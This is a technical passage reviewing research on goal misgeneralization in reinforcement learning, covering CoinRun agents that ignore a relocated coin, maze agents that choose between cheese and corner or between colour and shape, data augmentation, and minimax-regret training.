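Ordinary Procgen tests use the same set of backgrounds and objects as the training levels. To test agents on visuals they had never seen, Lee and colleagues split CoinRun's backgrounds, floors, characters and obstacles in half, then trained agents on 500 levels with one half and tested them on 1,000 levels with the other. Agents trained with cutout collected the coin in 39.8% of the test levels, and agents trained with random convolution did so in 58.7%. When Laskin and colleagues ran this kind of test with RAD, random convolution and colour jitter helped more than crop, whereas crop had helped more in BigFish and StarPilot. So the best augmentation depends on what will change between training and use, as well as on the game.

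These results are good evidence that agents can learn to clear pits and dodge enemies in unfamiliar surroundings, but they don't indicate whether the agents were looking for the coin, because it was still at the right-hand end of every test level.

Lee and colleagues also ran an experiment with photographs in which the test did distinguish between two interpretations of the task. All the dogs in the training set were bright and all the cats were dark, so a classifier could sort the pictures by animal or by brightness. The test set had dark dogs and bright cats. An ordinary network identified the animal correctly in 40.3% of the test pictures, compared with 84.4% for one trained with random convolution. If the designer had wanted to sort by brightness, random convolution would have reduced accuracy from 59.7% to 15.6%.

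### Later methods and learned transformations

Work since the Procgen results has tried to make strong alterations less disruptive. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* separates methods that only train on altered images, such as RAD, from those that add explicit penalties, such as DrAC. Newer methods it describes include SVEA (2021), which makes value estimates more stable under augmentation, and SADA (2024), which alters the inputs of both actor and critic and can use a wider range of alterations. The survey still lists old problems as limitations: strong alterations can add noise that disrupts training, and alterations that do not suit the task can interfere with learning important features.

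A 2022 method in the survey tries to protect those features automatically. It measures how much changing each pixel affects the agent's output, then alters only the pixels that have little effect. This protects the features the agent already uses, which may not be the ones the designer cares about. If an agent in CoinRun has learned to ignore the coin, the coin's pixels will have little effect on its decisions, so the method can alter them.

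More recent still is the idea of learning harmless transformations from data, so that nobody has to list them in advance. Zhang, Yu and Lan (2026), in *Operator-Guided Invariance Learning for Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, do this for simulated robots that receive numbers such as positions and speeds instead of images. Their method, VPSD-RL, first fits one model of how actions change the state and another of the reward r. It then searches for a direction X(s) in which to shift the state and a direction Y(a) in which to shift the action, such that the predicted reward stays the same:

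X(s) · ∇ₛr + Y(a) · ∇ₐr = 0

Here ∇ₛr and ∇ₐr are the rates at which the reward changes with the state and the action. Further equations require the shifted state to develop in the same way as the original. The method follows these directions in small steps to obtain a transformation g of states and a matching transformation h of actions. For each recorded move from s to s′ with action a, it can then add a copy that goes from g(s) to g(s′) with action h(a) and the same reward. It can also penalize the agent for treating the original and the copy inconsistently, much as DrAC does.

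If the equations hold exactly, g leaves the value of every state unchanged under optimal behaviour. If they hold only approximately, Zhang and colleagues prove under some smoothness assumptions that the value changes by at most

(ε_r + ε_L‖V*‖) / β.

The error in the reward is at most ε_r, and ε_L measures the error in how the state changes over time. The term ‖V*‖ reflects how large the optimal value function is and how sharply it varies, and β is the rate at which future rewards lose weight. With β = 0.1, a reward error of 0.02 can by itself change the value by up to 0.2. Small errors matter more when β is smaller, because the agent then gives more weight to distant rewards.

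VPSD-RL reached an average return of 5,822 on a simulated four-legged robot. The best of the other methods, which randomized the robot's dynamics during training, reached 5,150. The gain was modest for a one-legged robot, whose movements have less structure to exploit.

Even a method like this requires knowing what the reward depends on. In the corridor, let x be the agent's position and c the coin's, and suppose the reward is higher the closer the agent is to its goal. Since c is 6 in all the original training levels, the reward models −(x − 6)² and −(x − c)² fit the data equally well. With −(x − 6)², moving the coin alone leaves the reward unchanged, so the method could add copies of the data with the coin in other places and teach the agent to ignore it. With −(x − c)², the method would have to move the agent and the coin together to keep the reward unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee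 that the learned transformations become accurate covers only the kinds of situation that occur in the data, where the coin is always at 6.

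## CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun as usual, then moved the coin to find out whether successful agents were pursuing it.

The character starts at the far left and has to get past saws, pacing enemies and chasms. Touching the coin ends the run and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin always lay at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The agents trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. In the test levels, the coin lay in a random place that the character could reach.

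The agents still cleared the obstacles in the test levels, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This happened in several training runs with different random seeds. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment. Their paper, *CoinRun*, shows the agent jumping up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

The written reward does not cause this behavior, because it rewards the agent for getting the coin wherever the coin is. In the slides for a talk, Langosco and colleagues compare this result with a capability failure in the same game, which they produce by changing the image's contrast.

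### Why 100,000 levels left the goal open

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game whose levels vary a great deal. The level generator first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. In the paper's tests, agents using the better of two standard networks collected the coin in 67% of new levels after training on 100 levels. The figure was 80% after training on 500 levels, 96% after 4,000, and 98% when every training run used a fresh level.

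All of that improvement is in skill, and without it nobody would have seen the agents run past the coin. Langosco and colleagues list a varied training environment and a suitable proxy goal as the preconditions of goal misgeneralization. Variety matters because an agent trained on too few levels tends to memorize sequences of moves and would soon die in an unfamiliar level. The 100,000 levels met both conditions, since they were varied but gave the agent no more information about whether to pursue the coin or the wall than recoloured copies did in the corridor.

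This explains why the agents could learn the proxy, but not why they did. An experiment by Cobbe and colleagues may help explain that. To find out what score is trivially achievable in each Procgen game, they trained a policy with the screen masked. In CoinRun it still scored about 5 out of 10, so it reached the coin in roughly half of the levels. An agent can therefore get reward by moving right long before it can recognize a coin. After that, learning to avoid obstacles raises the score further, but learning what the coin looks like does not, because the agent will run into it anyway.

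### Coins picked up by accident

An agent that runs to the right will often run through the coin on the way, even if it isn't seeking the coin. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a policy that picked at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right and down got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the difference of 3.63 percentage points may come entirely from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck.

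Langosco and colleagues dealt with this problem by asking how often an agent would touch a coin it could not see. Suppose an agent runs past an invisible coin in 40 levels out of 100. If it also runs past a visible coin in 40 out of 100, seeing the coin has made no difference, even though the agent may have collected it in most of the other levels. The coin appears to attract the agent only if the agent runs past the visible coin in fewer than 40 levels.

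By this standard, even the agents that had always found the coin at the end showed some attraction to it, since they missed it less often than the baseline for an invisible coin. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found almost no attraction. Their agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. The percentages that Armstrong and colleagues report do not resolve the question, because their scoring differs. One of the original researchers confirmed to them that the first experiment had used a different baseline.

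### Moving the coin in 2% of levels

Langosco and colleagues then trained several agents, varying the percentage of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of levels sharply reduced goal misgeneralization, and higher percentages reduced it further.

It is surprising that so few levels were enough, because an agent loses little reward by ignoring the coin in them. Suppose such an agent still picks up the coin in 59% of the levels where it is randomly placed, as in the experiment by Armstrong and colleagues. It then misses the coin in at most 41% of these levels. They make up 2% of all levels, so the agent loses the reward in about 8 training runs out of 1,000, an average loss of about 0.08 points out of 10.

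Even a small share of failures, however, adds up to a large number. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues estimate that an optimal agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. 200 million steps would therefore contain between 400,000 and 4 million runs, and an agent that never changed its behavior would miss the coin thousands of times. In a shorter training run, 2% might not be enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later used mazes to study training when distinguishing levels are rare.

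Langosco and colleagues measured the agents' skill separately, in levels like those used in training, where the coin is usually at the end. They counted dying or getting stuck as capability failures. They measured goal misgeneralization in levels where the coin could be anywhere.

### To the wall, or just to the right?

"Reach the right-hand end" is only one description of what the agents learned to do instead of getting the coin. The agents' actor and critic share most of the network that processes the picture, but Langosco and colleagues examined them separately.

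The researchers compared the critic's estimates on 950 pictures from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no significant difference at any stage. They also mapped which pixels would change the critic's estimate most if altered slightly. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, although they concede that these maps alone cannot rule out some influence of the coin.

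To test the actor, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall should have stopped there, or come back after passing it. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. So "be at the wall" describes the critic fairly well, but the actor followed an even cruder rule, "move right".

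The different tasks of the critic and actor may partly explain the mismatch. The critic must predict how soon the reward will arrive, and the wall is a reliable sign that the end is near. The actor only has to choose the next move, and heading right worked everywhere in the level. Langosco and colleagues attribute the difference to inductive biases and point out that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true values. A designer who checked only the critic could therefore miss the problem.

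A later experiment suggests that the fixed-coin agent barely registers the coin. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained a second network on levels with random coins to select either the fixed-coin agent or an expert to make each move. A version given the raw picture selected the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. A version given only the fixed-coin agent's internal summary of the picture selected the expert less often when a coin was present (6.1%) than when there was none (13.4%). Its selections seemed to depend on ledges, where many of the coins lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin, which would also make it hard for the agent to detect a misplaced coin and request help.

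This evidence is indirect, since a second network might fail to use information that is there. But it is consistent with the critic's lack of response to the coin, and it would help explain why the agent jumps at the wall with the coin behind it.

### Cheese in a growing corner

Mazes make the choice between goals easier to observe. In Procgen's Maze game, a mouse looks for cheese, and there is exactly one direct route between any two squares. Once the routes to the cheese and to the corner split, the mouse cannot pick up the cheese on its way to the corner.

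Langosco and colleagues first trained an agent in mazes with the cheese always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a square region in that corner and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the agents became better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because going to the corner no longer guaranteed the reward.

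The game uses a grid of 25 by 25 squares, although many mazes fill only part of it. A region of size 5 covers 4% of the full grid, and one of size 16 covers 41%.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested the agent trained with a region of size 5 in about 5,200 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged and the cheese lay outside the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so neither "get the cheese" nor "go to the corner" describes its behaviour well.

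The agent's choices were also partly predictable. Using three distances, Mini and colleagues could predict whether it would get the cheese in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for predicting "cheese" every time. The three were the distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the length of the path from the fork to the cheese. The straight-line distance mattered even after they accounted for path length, so cheese just behind a wall attracted the agent more than cheese that was equally far to walk but farther away in a straight line. In mazes with pairs of coloured shapes, Brown and Young also found that trained agents can have quite orderly preferences even where training never required a choice.

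This agent also tracks the cheese's location internally. In a layer about halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels (each a small map of the maze) showed where the cheese was. They replaced the values in these channels with those the network computes for another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

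The difference between the mouse and the fixed-coin agent makes sense given their training. The cheese moved around within its region, so the mouse had to look for it at the end of each run. The coin never moved, so the agent would have gained nothing by looking for it.

### Coins in the last fifth of the level

Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position differently, by choosing how far along the level it should lie and dropping it from above until it landed on something solid. One group of agents trained with the coin in the rightmost 20% of the level, at 80%, 90% or 100% of the level's length with equal probability. These agents went on to collect coins anywhere in the level.

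The result is an average over ten training runs, each tested on 1,000 levels. Unlike the agents in the original set-up, these agents had a memory and could draw on about 100 million training levels instead of 100,000. The agents trained with a fixed coin still ran past it, so neither the memory nor the extra levels had solved the problem.

The three experiments vary two things at once, how often the reward leaves its usual place and how far it moves.

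| Experiment | Position in training | How often away from the usual place | Result with the reward anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues | Anywhere in 2% of levels, otherwise at the end | In at most 2% of levels | Much less goal misgeneralization |
| CoinRun, Shah and colleagues | Last fifth of the level | In about two thirds of levels | The agent collects the coin |
| Maze, agent studied by Mini and colleagues | Top right region of size 5 | In most mazes | Cheese in 71.4% of the mazes that force a choice |

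So there is no fixed distance at which the goal becomes clear. In CoinRun, small displacements were enough when they were common, and rare ones helped a lot when they were large. In the maze, common, small displacements were only partly effective.

A likely explanation is that the agent can learn a mixture of the goal and the proxy. In CoinRun, an obvious mixture is "run right until a coin comes into view, then go and get it". The character starts at the far left and, as Lee and colleagues describe, stays at the centre of the picture as it moves, so it will usually come close to the coin wherever the coin lies. A rule learned in the last fifth of the level therefore works in the other four fifths. The corresponding rule in the maze is "head for the top right until the cheese is near, then go and get it". This works well if the cheese is in the top right region, but fails if the cheese lies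 down a branch the mouse has already passed. The influence of straight-line distance on the mouse's choices fits this account.

If this is correct, Shah and colleagues' agents may have learned enough for ordinary CoinRun levels without learning to seek the coin in general. One could test this by starting the character in the middle of a level with the coin out of sight to its left. An agent with the mixed rule would run right and never find the coin.

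A designer who wants to settle the goal therefore has to consider such mixtures as well as the pure proxy. It would help to place the reward where running towards the usual spot leads away from it, often enough for the failures to affect training. Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty is anticipating every relevant kind of variation before deployment. For example, the need to vary the coin's position is easier to see after watching an agent run past the coin.

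### The test that is still missing

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a fixed-coin agent on augmented images and then moves the coin, which would directly connect these results to image augmentation. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues improved CoinRun scores on new levels by covering parts of the image with coloured rectangles. Of the eight alterations Raileanu and colleagues tested, random convolution worked best on CoinRun, and Lee and colleagues found that it also helped their agents with new visual themes. The coin stayed at the far right in all of these tests.

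Going by the corridor example, augmented agents should survive better in unfamiliar surroundings but still run past the coin. The network's biases could change this result slightly. The coin takes up very few pixels, so a rectangle can easily hide it, and random convolution changes its colour. Both augmentations could make the coin even harder to learn. Covering the wall might remove the landmark the critic relies on most, but an agent can follow the rule "move right" without seeing the wall or the coin.

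The number of coins collected would be an unreliable measure of an agent's goal in this test. An agent that survives longer because of augmentation gets further in each level and touches more coins by accident, so its score could rise without any change in its goal. Each agent would therefore need its own baseline, measured with the coin invisible. It would also help to train another group without augmentation but with the coin moved in 2% of levels, and to test both groups in familiar and unfamiliar surroundings. If the two problems are as separate as the corridor suggests, augmentation should mainly reduce deaths in unfamiliar surroundings, while moving the coin during training should mainly reduce runs that end at the wall without the coin.

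## A yellow line, a red line and a yellow gem: is colour irrelevant or the goal?

In CoinRun and in the cheese mazes, the agents could rely on where the reward usually was. Langosco and colleagues also ran an experiment that ruled this out, using a version of Procgen's Maze game with a yellow line in a random place in each maze instead of the cheese. After training, they replaced the yellow line with a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 test runs, not counting mazes in which it had to pass through the red line to get there.

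The agent was not simply attracted to gems. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version in which the agent trained on a yellow gem and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, except when it got stuck in a corner.

Whether this is a failure depends on what the designer wanted. If the goal is to reach a line, repainting the object changes neither the best route nor its value, so colour is a nuisance feature. If the goal is to reach something yellow, shape is the nuisance feature. If the goal is to reach a yellow line, both features matter and neither test object meets the goal. The training data fit all three goals because each training maze contained a single object that was both yellow and a line.

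### A thousand agents in small mazes

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in the original test. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, but the agent receives it shrunk to 64 by 64. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished in about half and the gem in only about 20%.

Suppose an agent has no preference and goes to whichever object it can see. If the two objects vanish independently, it sees only the gem in 40% of mazes, only the line in 10%, and both or neither in the other 50%, where it chooses at random. By this rough calculation, it would choose the gem about 65% of the time, so the shrinking may explain part of the 89%, but probably not all of it.

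To remove the problem, Ramanauskas and Şimşek built mazes of 5 by 5 squares in which both shapes stayed visible. They used pure colours, and they left no dead ends so that the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million runs. A trained agent took 4 steps on average to reach an object, compared with 96 for one that moved at random.

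Even in these mazes, an agent can step on one object by accident on its way to the other. When the researchers paired a yellow line with an invisible object, an agent stepped on the invisible one in about 20% of runs. So they treat choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference for it.

They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line and tested each one on the original choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Most of them strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference. But when the line was green, many of the agents preferred it to the gem, and when it was blue, some were much worse at reaching either object.

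Their proposed explanation starts with how a computer stores colour. A picture consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in the red and green channels and zero in the blue. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line by looking at red alone, at green alone or at both. All of these work equally well in training, but in the test they differ in which objects the agent can see against a black background.

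| Choice in the test | Visible in the red channel | Visible in the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | both | only the gem |
| Green line or yellow gem | only the gem | both |
| Blue line or yellow gem | only the gem | only the gem |

An agent that relies on the green colour channel would go for the gem when the line is red, because it cannot detect the line. When the line is green, it can detect both objects and choose by shape. An apparent switch from colour to shape may therefore come from one unchanged way of detecting the object. The original mazes had textured backgrounds with uneven amounts of red, green and blue, which may have made some channels more useful than others. With plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines became much more alike.

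If this explanation is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also tend to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They did, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a closer relationship. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may also have learned something about shape.

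Another result is harder to explain. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the object, and expected no misgeneralization. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about as many pursued the line as the gem.

### What the random seed decides

The agents within each group were trained the same way except for the random seed, a number that determines the network's initial weights and which mazes it trains on. Some seeds produced agents that preferred the gem, and others produced agents that preferred the green line. Success in training would not have revealed this difference, because both kinds of agent had learned to reach the yellow line.

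Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A designer who trained a handful of agents would almost certainly have missed this possibility.

A description of one trained agent's goal may therefore not hold for another agent trained the same way with a new seed. Langosco and colleagues saw the preference for the yellow gem in several training runs, though, so their result did not depend on a single seed.

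### Preferences among 24 objects

Brown and Young asked whether one can predict such preferences from an agent's training. They used 12 goal objects, combining three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring), and trained one agent on each in mazes of 8 by 8 squares. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other step. Brown and Young then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different red or black object. They left out blue in this second stage because they expected it to give results equivalent to red's, as each occupies a single colour channel. This gave them 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in all.

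For the tests, Brown and Young added the colour green and two shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. This made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran each agent 100 times on every pair and recorded which object it reached first, if any.

Training didn't require these choices to be consistent, so an agent might have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, the way chess ratings are calculated from game results. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the rest. Excluding near-ties, 89.73% of these predictions were correct. This average also includes 190 agents from a later part of the study.

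Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black had the weakest. The walls were also black, so an agent looking for a black object had to attend to its shape. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses more strongly than red things, but there were exceptions to this pattern. An agent trained on a red diamond, for example, strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds.

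Early goals also had a lasting effect on the agent's preferences. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent developed a weaker preference for the new one. For example, an agent that learned to fetch red diamonds and then red crosses became much less interested in crosses than an agent trained only on red crosses.

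Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed. Given how much the seed mattered in the yellow-line mazes, any one agent's preferences could be partly luck, but the averages over many agents are more reliable.

### A model with one value per feature

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the real network's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden variables, one for each of the four colours and six shapes, and simulates how training would change these variables.

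In a simplified version, each colour and each shape has a value, and an object's value V is the sum of the two. If a maze contains objects A and B, the agent reaches A first with probability

e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B) + 1),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. Suppose the maze contains only the goal, and the agent reaches it with probability p. Training in the model increases

p + τh(p), with h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

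The term h(p) is largest at p = 0.5, so it keeps the agent in the model from being perfectly reliable. The slope of the whole expression with respect to p is 1 − τV, so training stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. Brown and Young's best fit is τ = 0.698, which gives the goal a value of about 1.43 and a probability of about 81%.

The goal's colour and shape share any increase in its value in proportion to their *salience*, which is how readily the network learns to value each. Suppose red and diamond have a salience of 1 and cross has a salience of 2, roughly as in the fitted model. All values start at zero, and training stops when the goal's value reaches 1.5.

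If the agent trains on a red cross, the 1.5 is split into 0.5 for red and 1 for cross. If it trains on a red diamond, red and diamond get 0.75 each. If this second agent then trains on a red cross, the cross already has a value of 0.75 because it is red, so only another 0.75 is needed. Red gets 0.25 of this and cross gets 0.5.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
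| Red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The table reproduces the effects in the experiments. Diamond keeps its value of 0.75 after the agent moves on to crosses, and cross ends up with half the value it would have had without the earlier training. Reversing the training order changes which shape the agent prefers. An agent trained on the red diamond first would choose a blue diamond over a blue cross, even though its most recent training rewarded reaching a cross.

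In the full model, training on one feature can also affect the value of another. In the fitted version, for instance, training on diamonds makes circles more attractive, and training on rings makes crosses less attractive.

The model, which has 57 fitted parameters shared by all the agents, correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of comparisons that were not close. A version that considered only the last stage of training was correct in 77.3%. A version that included both stages but ignored their order was correct in 87.1%, so order seems to matter much less overall than it does in the example.

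### Adding an object that earns nothing

The other 190 agents trained with a *distractor* in the maze, an object that had no effect on the reward. In the model, if the agent reaches the goal with probability p_g and the distractor with probability p_d, each training step raises the value of the goal's features in proportion to 1 − p_g and lowers the value of the distractor's features in proportion to p_d. The value of a feature that both objects share changes in proportion to the difference, 1 − p_g − p_d, which is the probability of reaching neither.

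Suppose the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a red ring. At the start all values are zero, so each of the three outcomes has a probability of 1/3. The push on cross is 2/3 and the push on red is 1/3. Multiplying these by their saliences of 2 and 1 gives 4/3 and 1/3, so cross at first gains four times as much value as red. Without a distractor, cross would gain only twice as much as red.

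Distinguishing levels can explain this. An agent that pursues anything red may waste steps on the ring, so a maze with both the ring and the goal rewards attention to shape. A blue ring would not have this effect because it shares neither colour nor shape with the goal, so an agent that pursues red and one that pursues crosses would both ignore it.

Brown and Young fitted a version of the model only to agents trained without distractors, and it predicted the preferences of agents trained with distractors far better than random guessing. This supports the model's general treatment of distractors but does not directly test the red ring against the blue one.

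### Why colour won in one maze and shape in the other

Two papers give good reasons to expect networks to favour colour over shape. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) points out that a network needs only one pixel to identify a colour, whereas recognizing a shape is much harder. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen trained image classifiers on pictures in which colour and shape predicted the correct label equally well, then tried to read both features from the networks' internal activity. In one network, they could read colour almost perfectly but shape considerably less well, and shape was harder to read from some layers than before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, shape was easier to read. In each case, the feature that was easier to read after training had also been easier to read from an untrained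 network.

This fits the yellow gem but not Brown and Young's results. They attribute the importance of shape in their mazes to the inductive biases of convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters. They cite *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which tested whether image-recognition networks share children's tendency to apply a new word to things of the same shape. But Hill, Clark and colleagues argue in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017) that such networks favour shape because their training pictures have many more categories based on shape than on colour. Brown and Young's agents started from random weights and never saw those pictures, so that cannot be why they favoured shape.

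The agents may have followed colour partly because of how the objects were drawn. In the largest of the original mazes, the line and the gem covered only one to four pixels when visible, which left little shape to recognize. Brown and Young drew each object in a square of 16 by 16 pixels. But the agent also followed colour over shape in the small mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, where it could see the shapes. There, the yellow gem matched the training object in both the red and green channels, while the red line matched it in only one of them.

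The choice of features matters too. In Brown and Young's fitted model, the saliences of the shapes used as goals are 8.9 for cross, 6.1 for plus, 6.1 for ring and 3.5 for diamond, and those of the goal colours are 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red and 1.6 for black. Shapes average 6.2 and colours 3.6, but without the cross and black, the averages are 5.3 and 4.7. Much of the advantage of shape therefore comes from the cross, which is conspicuous, and black, which blends in with the walls. This makes the overall averages a poor basis for predicting which feature an agent will follow in a new environment.

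### Recolouring selects "line", reshaping selects "yellow"

A designer who wants to settle whether colour is irrelevant or the goal could add altered copies of the yellow-line mazes. Nobody seems to have tried both alterations in these mazes, so what follows is an untested argument.

If the designer repaints the line in random colours and keeps the reward for reaching it, some copies of the maze will reward reaching a red line, which contradicts the goal "anything yellow". If the designer instead replaces the line with random yellow shapes and keeps the reward, the copies contradict the goal "any line". The table adds two other goals that fit the original mazes.

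| Candidate goal | Fits the original mazes | Fits the recoloured copies | Fits the reshaped copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any line | yes | yes | no |
| Anything yellow | yes | no | yes |
| Yellow lines only | yes | no | no |
| Any object | yes | yes | yes |

As with the flag in the corridor, the copies add the designer's judgement of what does not matter. A designer who makes both kinds of copy, perhaps hoping for an especially robust agent, rules out both "any line" and "anything yellow", leaving only "any object" from the four goals.

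The goal "any object" fits every combination because each maze has only one object. To rule it out, the designer needs to add a second object that earns nothing, such as a gem next to the recoloured line. To teach "yellow lines only", the designer needs copies of the maze in which the reward also changes, so that red lines and yellow gems earn nothing.

Colour jitter and random convolution are standard alterations, but none of the alterations in the Procgen experiments turns a line into a gem. A designer who routinely randomizes colours may therefore favour the line over the colour as the goal without noticing the choice. Ignoring colour is right for many tasks. Lee and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to lift a block and tested it with tables, floors and blocks in new styles. The arm earned an average reward of 357 when trained with random convolution and 59 when trained without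 it.

Hill and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to testing the argument. Their agent was placed in a simulated room with two objects, given a one-word instruction and rewarded for bumping into the right object. The made-up word "dax" always referred to a black pencil, and the agent never saw another pencil or another black object in training. In the test, it was given the word "dax" and had to choose between, for example, a blue pencil and a black fork.

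The agent's choice depended on the other words it had learned. Agents that learned 20 words for shapes, with the objects for each word varying in colour much as in the recoloured copies, tended to choose the object with the same shape as the pencil. Agents that learned eight words for colours, with objects of varying shapes, strongly preferred the object with the same colour. Agents that learned eight words of each kind also favoured colour. The variation changed what the agents tended to assume about a new word, but it gave no direct evidence about what "dax" meant because it never involved the black pencil. Recolouring the yellow line, by contrast, would change the evidence about the line itself.

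## Mazes in which the two goals rarely come apart

In CoinRun, agents pursued the coin much more reliably when 2% of the training levels had it in a different place. A designer who never thought of moving the coin might have far fewer such levels, perhaps one in a thousand that the level generator produced by chance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied this case, first with two theorems and then with agents in three kinds of maze. In the simplest maze, a mouse looks for cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner.

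### A shortfall that training tolerates

Pursuing the proxy in a distinguishing level may reduce the return only slightly, so the paper adds a constant threshold C, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible return under the intended goal by more than C. A maze with the cheese near the mouse and away from the corner is C-distinguishing for C = 0.5, because a mouse that follows the proxy can go to the corner, stay there and earn 0. In a *non-distinguishing* level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. If C is above 0, some levels are neither, because some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short there, but none does so by more than C.

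Suppose a share α of training levels and a share β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. Goal misgeneralization is most likely when α is close to 0, and does the most harm when β is close to 1.

Ordinary training aims for the highest average return over the training levels, but in practice it stops somewhat short of that. The paper models this by assuming that training may produce any policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best. By the first theorem, if α is no larger than ε, at least one of these policies is optimal for the proxy in deployment and falls short of the intended goal there by more than βC on average.

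Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing (α = 0.01) and the tolerance on average loss is 0.02 (ε = 0.02). A mouse that always follows the proxy earns the best possible return in the other 99% of levels and loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level. Its average loss is therefore at most 0.01, so it passes training. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing and the mouse loses more than 0.5 in each, its average loss there is more than 0.45.

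Whether training finds such a policy depends on inductive biases. The theorem leaves these out, but Brown and Young try to predict their effects in their own mazes. An α greater than ε does not guarantee that a mouse is safe. With α at 0.05 and the same tolerance of 0.02, a mouse could lose everything in two fifths of the distinguishing levels and still pass, since 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. For example, it might find the cheese everywhere except in one part of the maze.

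### An adversary that picks levels by regret

The alternative is to judge a policy by the levels in which it does worst compared with what was possible. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected return under the intended goal and the maximum is over all policies π′. In *minimax regret* training, an adversary (a procedure for choosing levels) looks for the mix of levels with the highest average regret, and the agent learns to make that regret as small as possible.

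The second theorem guarantees that a policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best return in deployment, whatever α and β are. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest worst-case regret is 0. A policy within 0.02 of that has an average regret of at most 0.02 in any mix of levels, including the deployment levels. The mouse that always runs to the corner doesn't meet this bound, because if it loses 0.9 in a single maze, the adversary can choose that maze every time, however rare it would otherwise be.

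The adversary doesn't need information about the proxy, and it doesn't have to be perfect. If it finds levels whose regret is within 0.05 of the maximum, the guarantee in this example loosens from 0.02 to 0.07. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy whose return is within ε of the best in every possible mix of levels is an approximate minimax regret policy.

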